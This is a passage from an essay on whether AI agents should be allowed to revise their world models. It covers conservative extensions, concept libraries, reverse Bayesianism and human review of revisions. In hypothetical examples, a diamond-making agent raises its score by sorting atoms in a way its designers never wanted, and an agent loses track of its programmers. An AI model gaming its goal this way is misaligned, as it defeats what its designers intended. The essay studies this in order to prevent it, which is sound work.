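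This flexibility creates new ways to fail. Once the old Alexa had matched a request to an intent, it ran the same code every time. A language model works out which command to send each time, and it may choose the wrong device, omit a detail or tell the user it has done something it has not. Measuring whether this makes the assistant less reliable overall would require testing both versions on the same requests, including those the old one could only reject.

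### Which cause explains which loss

DEC wrote its concepts and rules by hand, so keeping them open to revision meant rewriting them every year. A program that could learn might have saved some of this labor, but it could not have worked everything out from past orders. Wright and colleagues note that some of AT&T's rules about which parts go together came from marketing decisions, not from the equipment. Somebody has to tell the program about such a rule, so the maintainers' freedom to add it mattered most.

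A better learner might have prevented the Tempe crash with the same four classes, by consistently recognizing Herzberg as a pedestrian. Better hand-written rules might have prevented it too. Letting the car invent concepts would have helped little in 5.6 seconds. It could have helped over months of driving, if the car had met enough people crossing between crosswalks to learn how they move, but Uber's engineers were already free to make that change between software versions.

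With Alexa+, Amazon changed the concepts and the learning method together, so its advantages over the old Alexa do not show how much each change contributed. A fairer test would compare a modern language model restricted to the old list of intents with the same model free to combine services. The restricted model would probably understand many more wordings than the old Alexa did, and anything more the unrestricted model could do would be the gain from a freer set of concepts. Even this gain would not come from letting the assistant revise its ontology while it works, since most of the model's concepts come from training.

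XCON comes closest to showing how much capability a freeze would remove, because its maintainers' workload indicates how fast a frozen copy would have gone out of date. That estimate depends on DEC and its customers noticing when the program was wrong. The maintainers could tell that something was missing when XCON couldn't complete an order, or when a computer didn't work after a technician assembled it. By contrast, Uber's software reported no sensor or system failures during the trip on which its car killed Herzberg.

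## Adding new concepts without changing old conclusions

DEC's maintainers changed about half of XCON's rules every year, and any change could have altered what the program concluded about parts it already handled correctly. Logicians call an addition that carries no such risk a conservative extension. A designer could let an agent make only additions of this kind, as a compromise between freezing its ontology and leaving it open.

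In logic, a theory consists of some axioms and everything that follows from them. Adding new terms and axioms to a theory produces a conservative extension if the larger theory proves no sentence in the old vocabulary that the old theory couldn't already prove.

A definitional extension is stricter because it must define each new term using old ones. Replacing every new term in a proof with its definition produces a proof in the old theory, so every definitional extension is conservative.

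In a theory of families whose only relation is "parent of", we can define a person's grandparent as a parent of one of that person's parents. The definition is convenient but adds no information about who is whose parent. If we then add the axiom that nobody is both a parent and a grandparent of the same person, the theory has a new implication about parents, that nobody has a child with their own child. This is false in Greek myth, where Jocasta is the mother of both Antigone and Antigone's father, Oedipus.

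An extension can be conservative without defining its new terms. Suppose we add "left-handed" and "right-handed", with the axiom that every person is exactly one of the two. We can't define "left-handed" in terms of parents, but the axiom is compatible with any family tree, so we can't use it to prove anything new about parents.

Extending the model appeals to a designer because the goal keeps its original definition. If the goal is that a machine should work, the extended model still contains "machine" and "works" with all their old axioms, so nobody needs a translation map. Any extension that keeps the old axioms preserves the old proofs. A conservative extension also adds no new conclusions about the goal. Ghilardi, Lutz and Wolter (2006), in *Did I Damage my Ontology?*, recommend checking for this condition whenever someone modifies an ontology that applications already rely on. Using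 the condition to govern an agent with a frozen ontology is an inference from their proposal.

The condition covers only additions, so it doesn't let the agent correct an old belief, as chemists had to when they discovered isotopes. The agent's behavior can also still change, because new shorthand can help it reach old conclusions in time to use them, as the concept of a pin does for a chess beginner. An agent with a badly written goal could therefore find a harmful plan that it would otherwise have missed.

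### What a definition saves

Definitions add no expressive power, but forbidding them can make statements much longer. For example, we can define "grandparent" as a parent's parent, which spans two generations, then define a term for a grandparent's grandparent, which spans four, and keep doubling. The twentieth definition is as short as the first, but if we expand it until only "parent" is left, that word occurs 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 times.

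A logician can avoid this particular explosion by writing the previous relation once instead of twice and stating that it holds for both pairs of people. The formula then grows by only a few symbols at each doubling. But an agent confined to the old vocabulary would first have to discover this trick.

Mathematical vocabulary grows in large part through definitions. Mathematicians can express most of their subject in set theory, whose only basic relation is membership, yet they keep naming new kinds of object. They also write definitions and theorems in a form that a computer can check, and collect them in libraries such as Mathlib. *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) describes expanding these libraries as crucial for verifying and automating mathematics, because the libraries contain only part of what mathematicians have written in ordinary language.

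Length matters even more to an agent that has to search for its solutions. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, describe a system that solves tasks by writing small programs and builds its own library of routines as it goes. It works in a cycle:

- It searches for programs that solve the tasks in its training set.
- It rewrites the programs it found to expose fragments that they share, and adds a fragment to its library if this makes the library and the programs shorter overall.
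- It trains a neural network, on old tasks and on tasks it has made up, to guide the next search.

In one experiment with lists of numbers, the system first learned a routine that filters a list, used it to define the largest element, and used that to define the nth largest. It could then sort a list by taking the nth largest element for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The system found this program, which has five function calls, in under ten minutes. Written using only the starting language, the same program has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding it by brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years.

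The difficulty of searching for a program is roughly the number of options at each step raised to the power of the program's length. Suppose there are 10 options at each step. A program of 32 calls is then one of 10³² possibilities. Adding 20 routines to the library raises the options to 30, but if they shorten the program to five calls, it is one of only about 24 million.

Ellis and colleagues also tested versions of the system that could not form new routines or had no neural network, along with several older methods. In drawing pictures and building towers from blocks, none of these solved more than 60 percent of the test tasks, while the full system solved nearly all of them. On text editing, the full system's success rate within ten minutes rose from 3.7 percent before learning to 79.6 percent afterward, though this includes the effect of training the network. In a harder test, the system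 started with little more than arithmetic and routines for handling lists, built up vector algebra, and then learned 93 percent of a set of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities.

Every routine in these libraries is a definition. The system would therefore have lost much of its performance under a freeze that forbids new definitions, but none under a rule that allows only definitional extensions.

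### Libraries for language models

A language model already has many concepts from its training, so it may gain less from building a library of its own. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) examined two systems meant to build such libraries, TroVE and LEGO-Prover, and found that neither directly reused the tools it had learned, so the improvements their designers had reported must have had other causes. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) looked more closely at LEGO-Prover, which stores lemmas (statements proved on the way to a larger result), and concluded that its lemmas were too specific to help with other problems.

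More recent systems have done better. *DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adapts the cycle of Ellis and colleagues to theorem proving with language models. It groups similar intermediate results, looks for a more general lemma that covers each group, and discards lemmas it rarely uses, which keeps the library below 100 lemmas. Adding a lemma is the safest kind of extension, because a lemma introduces no new terms and already follows from the theory.

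They compared the system with Hilbert, which breaks theorems into parts but doesn't reuse lemmas across problems. Both systems used Gemini 3.1 Pro. The totals below combine the results from their six problem sets.

| Field | Problems | Hilbert solved | DreamProver solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inequalities | 154 | 62% | 71% |
| Number theory | 106 | 23% | 42% |
| Combinatorics | 43 | 40% | 63% |
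| All | 303 | 45% | 60% |

The two systems differ in more than the library, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from reusing lemmas.

*VeriBase* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating it. The task was to write a program in Lean, a language whose checker verifies proofs, and prove that the program meets its specification. VeriBase turns finished solutions into a library of general routines and theorems about them. For example, one solution contained a routine that inserts a number into a list sorted by last digit, and VeriBase generalized it to lists sorted by any property. The library has 1,609 pieces of code and 3,239 theorems.

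Without a library, language models solved 63.0 percent of the tasks on average across three benchmarks. With the general library, which came from other tasks, they solved 73.0 percent, and a second library built from tasks like those in each benchmark raised this to 78.5 percent. On a fourth benchmark, which uses whole software projects, the experimenters removed the supporting theorems that people had written. VeriBase's library then raised the success rate from 56.3 to 77.0 percent. One model, GLM 5.2, reached 81.0 percent with this library and 84.0 percent with the human-written theorems.

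An agent can get this benefit without starting from human mathematics. The agent in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (2026) began with only the basic rules of a formal system and stored the theorems it found. Those theorems improved its later searches, and also those of a language model that received them as lemmas.

In all these experiments, an agent without the library could have stated and proved the same things. The gains are therefore in what an agent can find in limited time, which is usually what matters in practice. The experiments do not measure how useful a concept would be if the old vocabulary had no equivalent for it.

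### The theoretician's dilemma

A new concept that is not allowed to change any old conclusion seems unable to improve the agent's predictions about old matters. Philosophers of science have discussed a similar puzzle about unobservable things such as fields and atoms. *The Theoretician's Dilemma* (Hempel, 1958) starts with the generalization that wood floats on water and iron sinks. This generalization has exceptions, since some woods sink and a hollow iron ball can float. Scientists can do better by introducing specific gravity, an object's weight divided by its volume. A solid object floats on a liquid if its specific gravity is lower than the liquid's.

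But this law doesn't need the new term. It can say that an object floats if its weight divided by its volume is lower than the same ratio for the liquid. The dilemma generalizes this case to all theoretical terms. If they do their job, they connect some observations with others, and a law could connect those observations directly. Terms that don't do this job aren't needed anyway, so theoretical terms are unnecessary in both cases.

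Hempel questioned this conclusion, in part because many scientific terms have no full definition in observable terms. The psychologist Edward Tolman defined "the rat expects food at a certain place" to mean that if the rat is put in a test maze, it will run down the path toward that place. In standard logic, an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false, so by this definition every rat that has never been put in the maze expects food. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap instead proposed a partial definition, under which a rat that is put in the maze expects food if and only if it runs down that path. This definition leaves open whether any other rat expects food.

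A partial definition of this kind is a conservative extension, but a second test for the same concept usually makes it non-conservative. Return to the repair robot, which can't tell fault A from fault B, and suppose that its ontology does include whether a machine hums. It could add "fault A" with two tests:

- Among machines that receive repair A, those with fault A are exactly the ones it fixes.
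- Among machines that the robot listens to, those with fault A are exactly the ones that hum.

Together, these imply that whenever the robot listens to a machine and then carries out repair A, the repair will work if and only if the machine hummed. This prediction doesn't mention fault A, and the old theory did not prove it, so the extension is not conservative. The prediction would also let the robot choose the right repair every time.

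So a conservative rule forbids a new concept from adding the conclusions that would make it useful for prediction. The robot could still learn from its records, in the old vocabulary, that repair A works on machines that hum. After that, adding "fault A" is conservative. A designer who adopts the rule therefore needs to let the agent learn new laws in the old vocabulary, and the guarantee that old conclusions stay the same then applies only to the step of adding a concept.

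Lutz recounts in *On Hempel on Hempel* that Hempel later called the picture of scientific theories behind his essay misleading. That picture divides a science's vocabulary into observational and theoretical terms. For a frozen agent, at least, the corresponding division is easy to make, because the old vocabulary is whatever the model contained when it was frozen.

### Craig's theorem and endless axioms

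The logician William Craig proved that, in one sense, a theory can always do without its new terms if a computer can list its axioms. The computer derives the theory's theorems one after another and prints only those in the old vocabulary, so every old-vocabulary conclusion eventually appears. The printout is still a poor set of axioms, because someone checking whether a given sentence is on it might wait forever.

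Craig's trick is to print the first sentence in the list once, the second as "B and B", the third as "C and C and C", and so on. Repeating a sentence doesn't change its meaning, but the number of copies shows its place in the list. To check whether a sentence is an axiom, we count the copies, run the computer until it reaches that place, and compare the two sentences. If we can divide the sentence into copies in more than one way, we try each. These axioms contain no new terms and prove exactly the same sentences in the old vocabulary as the original theory.

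This supports the first half of Hempel's dilemma, but the replacement has little practical use. It usually has infinitely many axioms, and the procedure for recognizing them still uses the original theory, including its new terms. An agent with only the old vocabulary would have no obvious way to find these axioms.

Stephen Kleene, and later Craig and Robert Vaught, proved that new terms can do the reverse and make an infinite list of axioms finite. Suppose a language can express only whether two things are identical. To state in it that there are infinitely many things, we need an endless list of axioms: there are at least two things, at least three, and so on. If we may add the relation "comes before", three axioms are enough:

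- Nothing comes before itself.
- If a comes before b, and b comes before c, then a comes before c.
- Everything comes before something.

Any infinite collection can be put in such an order, so the extension is conservative. No definition could have achieved this, because replacing the new term with its definition would give a finite list of axioms in the old vocabulary, and no such list exists. Kleene's result covers languages without identity, and Craig and Vaught's extends to languages with identity, for any theory that has only infinite models and whose axioms a computer can list.

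An agent has finite memory, so it can store three axioms but not an endless list. Banning new concepts can therefore reduce its capability even when those concepts wouldn't change any old conclusions, and allowing it to add definitions doesn't always prevent this loss.

A similar effect occurs with probabilities. Suppose the robot's pump fails with probability 0.1 in a dry week and 0.5 in a humid one, and each week has a 90 percent chance of being like the week before. A robot with the concept of humidity needs only these three numbers to predict failures from its records. Without the concept, it can still notice that failures cluster. The chance of a failure is about 0.25 after a week without one, 0.41 after a week with one, and 0.44 after two failures in a row. But the exact probability depends on the pump's whole history, so a rule that looks back a fixed number of weeks can only approximate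 it. In practice the loss is small, because a rule that looks back far enough comes very close.

The robot gains much more if it also gets a humidity sensor. Suppose the weather is independent from week to week, so the old model correctly predicts a failure rate of 0.3 for every week. Adding humidity doesn't change that prediction or any other old probability, which makes it the natural counterpart of a conservative extension. But when the sensor reports a humid week, the predicted failure rate rises to 0.5. The designer's guarantee therefore holds only until the first observation in the new terms. A definitional extension keeps the guarantee after such observations, because observing a defined term is the same as observing the old terms in its definition.

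### The cost of checking each addition

A designer who allows conservative additions also needs a way to recognize them. Researchers have studied this problem for description logics, a family of languages for writing ontologies that a computer can reason about. These ontologies are lists of statements about concepts, such as "every web service has a provider, an input and an output."

Ghilardi and colleagues imagine a developer who adds "my web service" to this ontology. It takes an integer and an array as inputs, and no integer is an array. This addition is conservative. She then adds that it also takes a user ID, which is neither an integer nor an array. Previously, all the inputs of "my web service" could have been integers or arrays, but the new statement rules that out. Ghilardi and colleagues call a concept that is ruled out in this way a witness concept. They want software to find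 one and show it to the developer so she can decide whether she intended the change.

How hard the check is depends on the language:

| Language | What it can express | Worst-case time for the check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EL | "and", "some" | Exponential |
| ALC | also "or", "not", "only" | Double exponential |
| ALCQI | also counting and reversed relations | Double exponential |
| ALCQIO | also names for individuals | No algorithm always works |

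A double-exponential quantity such as 2^(2ⁿ) is about 4 billion when n is 5 and 18 quintillion when n is 6. *Conservative Extensions in the Lightweight Description Logic EL* (Lutz and Wolter) proves the result for EL. Ordinary reasoning in EL is fast, so even there the check is much harder than using the ontology. *Conservative Extensions in Expressive Description Logics* (Lutz, Walther and Wolter, 2007) proves the results for the two largest languages. The ALCQIO result also rules out a general check for OWL-DL, a widely used ontology language that contains ALCQIO. In ALC, the shortest witness concept can be triple exponential in length, far too long for a developer to read.

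These are worst cases, and real ontologies can be easier. In *Logical Difference Computation with CEX2.5*, Konev, Ludwig and Wolter describe a working tool that finds such differences for EL ontologies without circular definitions. They tested it on versions of the US National Cancer Institute's ontology.

Whether an extension is conservative can also depend on the language used to state the conclusions. In an example from Lutz and colleagues, a university's ontology includes introductory lectures on theoretical computer science. The extension adds that each of these lectures covers automata theory and complexity theory, which are different subjects. If the language can express counts, there is a new conclusion about an old concept, namely that each of these lectures has at least two subjects. The extension is conservative if the language can't express counts, because that conclusion can't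 be stated. A designer would therefore have to run the check in a language at least as expressive as the one used for the goal.

A stricter condition avoids this dependence by requiring that every situation the old ontology allows can be filled in with the new concepts so that the new axioms hold. Suppose the old ontology states that everyone has a friend and a neighbor, and a new axiom states that everyone has a left-handed friend and a neighbor who isn't left-handed. The addition fails the stricter condition because a person's only friend may also be her only neighbor. ALC can't express that the two are the same person, so the addition passes the ordinary check. Lutz and colleagues recommend the stricter condition for queries over data, because it guarantees that answers in the old vocabulary stay the same whatever old-vocabulary data someone adds. But they prove that no algorithm can always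 check it, even in ALC.

This is awkward for an agent that often adds concepts. The agent of Pan and colleagues entered 742 concepts over 25 games, or about 30 per game. An agent extending an ontology in ALC at that rate could check each addition against the latest version, or all its additions together against the original. The first way takes less time in the worst case, because the time is double exponential only in the size of what is new and single exponential in the rest. But it also rejects harmless changes. Adding the user ID in the web-service example changes a conclusion about "my web service", which the developer had added herself, but no conclusion about web services in general. A designer who cares only about the original vocabulary would want to allow this change, but would need the slower check to find out that it is harmless.

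Definitions avoid the problem, because a program can recognize them by their form: the term must be new, and its definition may use only terms the agent already had. Checking this takes little longer than reading the definition. A workable policy might let the agent add definitions freely and send every other addition to a person. Under that policy, the repair robot could name the machines that hum as soon as it found the name useful. The pump robot would have to wait for someone to approve "humidity", because nothing in its records of pumps and failures defines the word.

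## When evidence contradicts the old concepts

The pump robot has to wait for someone to approve "humidity", but it can keep everything it already believes. An agent limited to conservative extensions is worse off when one of its old beliefs is false, because it can never retract that belief.

The agent that makes diamond, defined as carbon atoms bound to four others, might have a theory of chemistry with the axiom that every carbon atom has a mass of 12 units. It might then find carbon-14, whose atoms bond like other carbon atoms but have a mass of 14. If it counts them as carbon and keeps the axiom, its theory contradicts itself. In standard logic, a contradictory theory proves every sentence, including "this plan makes the most diamond" for any plan.

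The agent can drop the axiom and count the new atoms as carbon, which logicians call revision. *Belief Revision from Probability* (2023) describes the core idea of the orthodox theory, which is that if a discovery is compatible with an agent's beliefs, the agent should add it, draw the consequences and leave everything else alone. Carbon of mass 14 isn't compatible with the axiom, so the agent has to decide what to give up.

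The agent can also keep the axiom and classify the new atoms as a new kind, say "heavy lookalikes". This is a conservative extension as long as the old theory allows unlisted kinds of atom. It doesn't hurt the agent's predictions either, because it can still learn how lookalikes bond and what they weigh. But the goal is defined only in terms of carbon, so a single lookalike inside a diamond doesn't count, and neither do its four neighbors, since each now has only three carbon neighbors.

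If a share f of the atoms are lookalikes, mixed in at random, then a share (1 − f)⁵ of all the atoms still counts. Carbon-14 is too rare in nature for this to matter, but about 1.1 percent of natural carbon is carbon-13, which also violates the axiom, so the agent would count only about 95 percent of an ordinary diamond. It could then raise its score by sorting atoms by weight, a laborious task that its designers almost certainly never wanted.

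The old theory in effect had two tests for carbon, how an atom bonds and what it weighs, and until now they had always given the same result. An agent that classifies the new atoms separately treats weight as the deciding test, only because the designer wrote the weight down as an axiom. If the designer had also written that every atom that bonds this way is carbon, the agent couldn't classify the new atoms separately, and without permission to revise its theory it couldn't resolve the contradiction.

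An agent may also explain the evidence away. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes a diamond-making agent that has vast computing power but can consider only universes made of classical atoms, with no nuclei or quantum effects. Its simplest explanation of a quantum experiment is an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent sees. This hypothesis can predict the agent's observations well, but it leads the agent to try to make diamond in the universe outside the supposed computer. The article doesn't predict what the agent would do there. An agent with less computing power would more likely blame its scales, much as the corridor agent blamed its feet.

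### Keeping the old odds

Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a probabilistic counterpart of conservative extension. When an agent learns of new possibilities, it should keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. If P is the old probability and P⁺ the new one, then for old events A and B

P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B)

When a new concept only splits old possibilities, as humidity splits weeks into humid and dry, the agent keeps the probability it gave each old possibility. When the agent adds a possibility that excludes the old ones, it lowers all their probabilities by the same factor to give the new one its share. Karni and Vierø point out that the set of possibilities grows in this kind of learning, whereas ordinary Bayesian learning shrinks it.

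Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues against the rule with two cases. In the first, you are staying at a flat that Bob shares with his landlord. You hear someone singing in the shower and give each of the two a probability of 0.5 of being the singer. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. If the rule covers every pair of old events, it fails here. "The singer is Bob" and "the singer is a tenant" started with equal probabilities and would have to stay equal, which forces the probability that the singer is another tenant to zero.

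A restricted version of the rule does better here. It keeps the ratio between two old events only if the new possibility doesn't favor one of them over the other. The landlord and Bob meet this condition, because if another tenant is singing, neither of them is. If you give the other tenant a probability of 0.2, the restricted rule leaves 0.4 each for the landlord and Bob, which seems right. The probability that the singer is a tenant rises from 0.5 to 0.6, which also seems right, because there may now be two tenants.

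In her other case, you are about to toss a fair coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. Heads and "lion" each have a probability of 0.5. You then learn that some of these coins show Stonehenge on the tails side, and you again give the new possibility a probability of 0.2. The restricted rule keeps the ratio between heads and "lion", so each gets 0.4, and tails rises to 0.6. But the coin is still fair, so the sensible probabilities are 0.5 for heads, 0.3 for the lion and 0.2 for Stonehenge. An agent that followed the restricted rule would pay up to 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on tails and is worth only 50 cents.

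The old probabilities are the same in the two cases, so no formula that uses only them can give the right answer in both. Mahtani concludes that the agent's earlier dispositions toward the possibility it hadn't thought of, such as how surprised it would be, must determine the answer. A designer could build such dispositions into an agent only for roughly familiar kinds of surprise.

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, defends the rule by splitting the change into two stages. The agent first revises its set of possibilities, and only then extends its beliefs to the new set. In the flat example, the old event "Bob" would carry over as "Bob", and in the coin example, "lion" would carry over as "tails", whatever the picture. Once the agent has chosen how to carry over the old events, keeping the ratios gives the right answer in both cases. This seems to be the best defense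 of the rule, but that choice is a small translation map, and the rule doesn't determine it.

Steele and Stefánsson give another argument against the rule in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*. Suppose you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she had to work late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Someone then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you, which you hadn't considered. Merely thinking of this new possibility changes the odds between two old ones, by making an affair less likely relative to their being warm friends.

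A defender can again split the change into a growth in awareness, which keeps the ratios, and ordinary learning, which then alters them. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) presents such a model, in which the simple rule is the special case where the learning step does nothing. Steele and Stefánsson think the split is artificial, because nothing seems to happen between the two steps to justify the learning. They may be right about the suspicious partner, but the objection is weaker against a design for an artificial agent, whose programmer can choose the order of its updates.

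Unlike the second tenant and the Stonehenge coin, the isotope discovery rules out an old possibility (that all carbon weighs 12 units) as well as adding new ones. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) extended the theory to such discoveries in a later paper, also called *Reverse Bayesianism*. The agent gives the refuted possibilities zero probability and keeps the probability ratios among the surviving ones.

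Even then, the rule would have accepted any figure for the other tenant, so the choice of 0.2 was arbitrary. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, points this out and asks why an agent should trust its old ratios at all once it has found that the list of possibilities behind them was defective. In his own version, the agent holds several sets of probabilities, with a different degree of confidence in each, and may switch from one to another after a discovery.

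People seem to do something similar. *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants encountered events they had not foreseen. It found no systematic departure from the rule when the new situation still contained elements of the old one. When the whole regime might have changed, participants eventually abandoned their old model for a completely different one. This doesn't show that they were right to switch, but an agent forbidden to revise its world model could not have done so.

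### Enriching concepts or replacing them

The psychologist Susan Carey distinguishes enriching a set of concepts from replacing it. A child who learns that penguins can't fly enriches what she knows about birds, but one who learns to tell weight from density has to give up an earlier concept that combined the two. Dropping the axiom about carbon's mass falls somewhere in between, because the agent corrects a belief but can keep using the word "carbon" for nearly all the same atoms.

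Physics offers a clearer case of replacement. Newton's mechanics predicts that light from a moving flashlight travels faster than light from a stationary one, by the speed of the flashlight. In fact, both travel at the same speed. Special relativity explains this by replacing Newton's concept of time, in which all observers agree on whether two events happen at the same time. In relativity, two observers in relative motion can disagree about that, and neither is wrong. Steele and Stefánsson use the theory as a counterexample to reverse Bayesianism because nineteenth-century physicists had not considered it, and considering it later changed physicists' relative confidence in old claims about the speed of light.

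Yet most of what Newton's theory implies about slow objects remains almost exactly true. If someone on a train throws a ball forward, relativity gives its speed over the ground as

(u + v) / (1 + uv/c²)

where u is the speed of the train, v the speed of the throw and c the speed of light. With both speeds at 30 meters per second, the result differs from Newton's 60 by less than a trillionth of a meter per second. A strict ban on changing old conclusions would have blocked relativity over differences of this size.

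The physicist Hendrik Lorentz kept Newton's assumption that all observers share one time. He supposed that objects moving through the ether, a substance then thought to fill space, become shorter and that their clocks run slow. His mature theory predicts the same measurements as special relativity, so an agent with a frozen vocabulary but revisable laws could have predicted them too. It would have had to believe in a state of rest that no experiment can detect. The loss would have come later, when the agent tried to develop a theory of gravity without the concept of spacetime, on which Einstein based his.

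Philosophers disagree about which kind of change is typical. Steele and Stefánsson hold that growing awareness is best understood as replacing the old set of possibilities with an entirely new one, because a new idea can alter how every old claim relates to the others. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, holds that it is always refinement, in which the agent learns to make finer distinctions. Her view requires a catch-all possibility, such as "something I haven't thought of", which later discoveries divide up. She argues that the usual objections to catch-alls fail.

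A catch-all category in a frozen ontology would give the agent somewhere to file new kinds of atom, but it wouldn't help with the axiom that carbon weighs 12 units, which allows no exceptions. To protect the theory completely, the designer would have to add "unless something unforeseen is going on" to every axiom, and then none of them would make firm predictions. Uber's software had a catch-all class, but its engineers still had to decide what motion to assume for objects in it.

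Neither side counts cases, so a designer can't learn from the dispute how often an agent will need to replace its basic concepts. The systems described earlier give a rough idea of how often it will need to make corrections. DEC changed about half of XCON's rules every year. Pan and colleagues' game-playing agent withdrew 143 of the 742 concepts it entered, or 19 percent, within 25 short games. Many of these changes probably corrected false or outdated rules and didn't introduce anything as deep as a new concept of time. If that is typical, forbidding all corrections will reduce capability far more than forbidding only the replacement of basic concepts.

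### Revision with human approval

A designer can let the agent propose revisions and have people decide whether to accept them. Arbital suggests that this might work if programmers can read the changes to the agent's representation fast enough, or if most routine changes leave certain levels of the model intact. According to the entry, it is more likely to work for an agent built from known algorithms, whose representation might not change suddenly. The entry doesn't estimate how much programmers would have to read or what would be lost by waiting for them, so the figures below are illustrative.

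With a service price of 0.30, the concept of humidity saves the pump robot 0.10 a week, so the robot loses 0.40 in total if approval takes four weeks. Over five years of use, it still gets 98 percent of the benefit. In general, if a revision stays useful for a time L and approval takes a time D, the agent keeps a share of 1 − D/L of the benefit. An ARC-AGI-3 game played at the typical human pace lasts seven minutes, so a ten-minute review would finish after the game had ended.

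Delays also add up when one revision depends on another. An agent that needs five revisions, each of which depends on the one before, would wait 20 weeks instead of four. It could save time by working out all five before requesting approval, but then it would be reasoning with unapproved concepts.

How long a revision waits depends on how busy the reviewers are. The table assumes they can handle ten revisions a week on average. It uses the simplest standard queue model, in which revisions arrive at random and some take much longer to review than others.

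| Revisions proposed per week | Average time until a decision | Average number undecided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.2 weeks | 1 |
| 9 | 1 week | 9 |
| 9.9 | 10 weeks | 99 |
| 12 | keeps growing | grows by about 2 a week |

If each undecided revision causes a capability loss of 0.10 a week, the total loss rises from 0.10 a week in the top row to 9.90 in the third, although the agent proposes only about twice as many revisions. An agent that gets better at noticing its mistakes will propose more revisions, so with a fixed team of reviewers, the capability loss will tend to rise as the agent improves.

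Reviewing all 742 concepts of Pan and colleagues' agent would take about 124 hours at ten minutes each, and reviewing only the 143 withdrawals would take about 24 hours. By comparison, a person playing at the typical pace would take about three hours to play all 25 games once.

An agent that can add possibilities freely but needs approval to correct old beliefs may make bad decisions before the corrections are approved. In an example from Karni and colleagues, an injured athlete believes that a painkiller gives him a 50 percent chance of competing next month, and that otherwise he will compete next year. He then discovers that the drug is highly addictive. This adds the possibility that he will never compete again, and it also means that he can't compete next month if he takes the drug. He therefore shouldn't take it. But if he has added the new possibility and not yet corrected his old belief,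 he may still decide to take the drug.

Suppose competing next month is worth 1, competing next year 0.5 and never competing 0, and the athlete gives the new possibility a probability of 0.2. The two old possibilities then have a probability of 0.4 each, so taking the drug is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6, against 0.5 for abstaining. Once he also rules out next month, the drug is worth only 0.33. An agent that adds possibilities at once but waits four weeks for permission to correct its beliefs would spend those weeks in the same position as the athlete before he rules out next month. A designer can avoid this by treating the addition and the correction as one request, and by having the agent postpone any decision that depends on it. The capability cost then includes whatever the agent leaves undone while it waits.

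#### Sending fewer revisions to people

Arbital's suggestion about levels could shorten the queue for human review. Arbital suggests that a realistic agent would use a map with several levels, thinking about wings when it designs an airplane and about atoms when it does chemistry. If the diamond goal identifies carbon by its chemical bonding, the agent can discover neutrons without affecting the goal. A person would then need to review only the revisions that affect a term in the goal. If one in twenty did, reviewers would see about seven of the 143 withdrawals.

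Sorting the revisions is hard, though. When the Arbital entry was written, nobody had proposed a formal way to do probability theory with multi-level maps. According to the entry, an agent would also probably find more efficient ways of representing diamonds long before it discovered new physics. Many of the changes that reach reviewers might therefore come from more efficient representations instead of new facts, and a reviewer would have to confirm that each new representation still refers to the same things.

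The agent could also ask its programmers only when the answer would change what it does. Arbital recommends that an agent with several candidate readings of its goal ask its programmers instead of averaging over the readings, especially if they lead to different strategies. The agent could also apply an automatic filter, adopting a new ontology only when its value judgments agree with those of the old one. But an agent that relies on asking must still be able to find its programmers, and it may lose track of them if its definition of "programmer" is part of the ontology under revision. A commenter on the entry replies that the process that first taught the agent what a programmer is should be able to teach it again under the new theory. That is plausible if the agent learned the concept from experience, but less so if a designer wrote it in by hand.

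#### What a reviewer would have to understand

A reviewer of the isotope revision would first need to judge the evidence, since a faulty scale could also give a reading of 14. She would then need to find out which other conclusions depend on the old axiom. For example, an agent that counts carbon atoms by weighing a sample and assuming each atom weighs 12 units would overcount pure carbon-14 by 17 percent.

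She would also have to know why the owner wanted the diamond. Carbon-14 is radioactive, and half of it turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. This hardly matters if he wants the diamond for a drill bit. If he wants it to last for a million years, counting carbon-14 as carbon would be a serious mistake, and the proposed change to the axiom about mass wouldn't mention decay. If all 143 revisions contained a problem like this, a reviewer who catches 99 percent of them would still have a 76 percent chance of missing at least one.

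Knowing the facts may not be enough, either. Arbital compares the question about carbon-14 with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. Even if everyone agreed about a chimpanzee's brain and abilities, people would still disagree about how much to care about the chimpanzee. An agent whose goal mentions people might propose to redefine "person" in terms of brain regions, because that predicts behavior better. The reviewer would need enough neuroscience to see whether the new definition includes chimpanzees, and would then have to decide whether it should.

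## Freezing only the concepts used to judge outcomes

Human review greatly reduces the agent's capability, partly because the agent can't use a new concept to make predictions until someone approves it. The mildest degree of freezing avoids this wait because it restricts only the concepts the agent uses to judge outcomes. A commenter in an online discussion of ontological crises briefly suggested this approach, under which an agent that learned its physics was wrong could correct the physics and still care about the same objects.

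The comment doesn't describe an algorithm, but an agent of this kind would have to do roughly the following for each plan:

- It predicts the possible outcomes in the terms of its current model.
- It translates each outcome into the frozen terms.
- It scores the translated outcomes.
- It compares the plan's average score with those of other plans and picks the best.

If x is an outcome in the new terms and v a description in the frozen terms, the value of plan a is

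Σₓ P(x | a) Σᵥ T(v | x) U(v)

P is the agent's predictive model, which can change without limit. U is the score, which is frozen along with the list of descriptions. T is the translation map, like de Blanc's map between corridors.

This design removes the pump robot's entire capability cost of lacking the concept of humidity, which is 0.10 a week when a service costs 0.30. The anchored robot can add humidity to its predictive model as soon as the concept is useful, and then service the pump only in humid weeks. Its goal is defined only in terms of failures and services, so it never has to translate "humidity".

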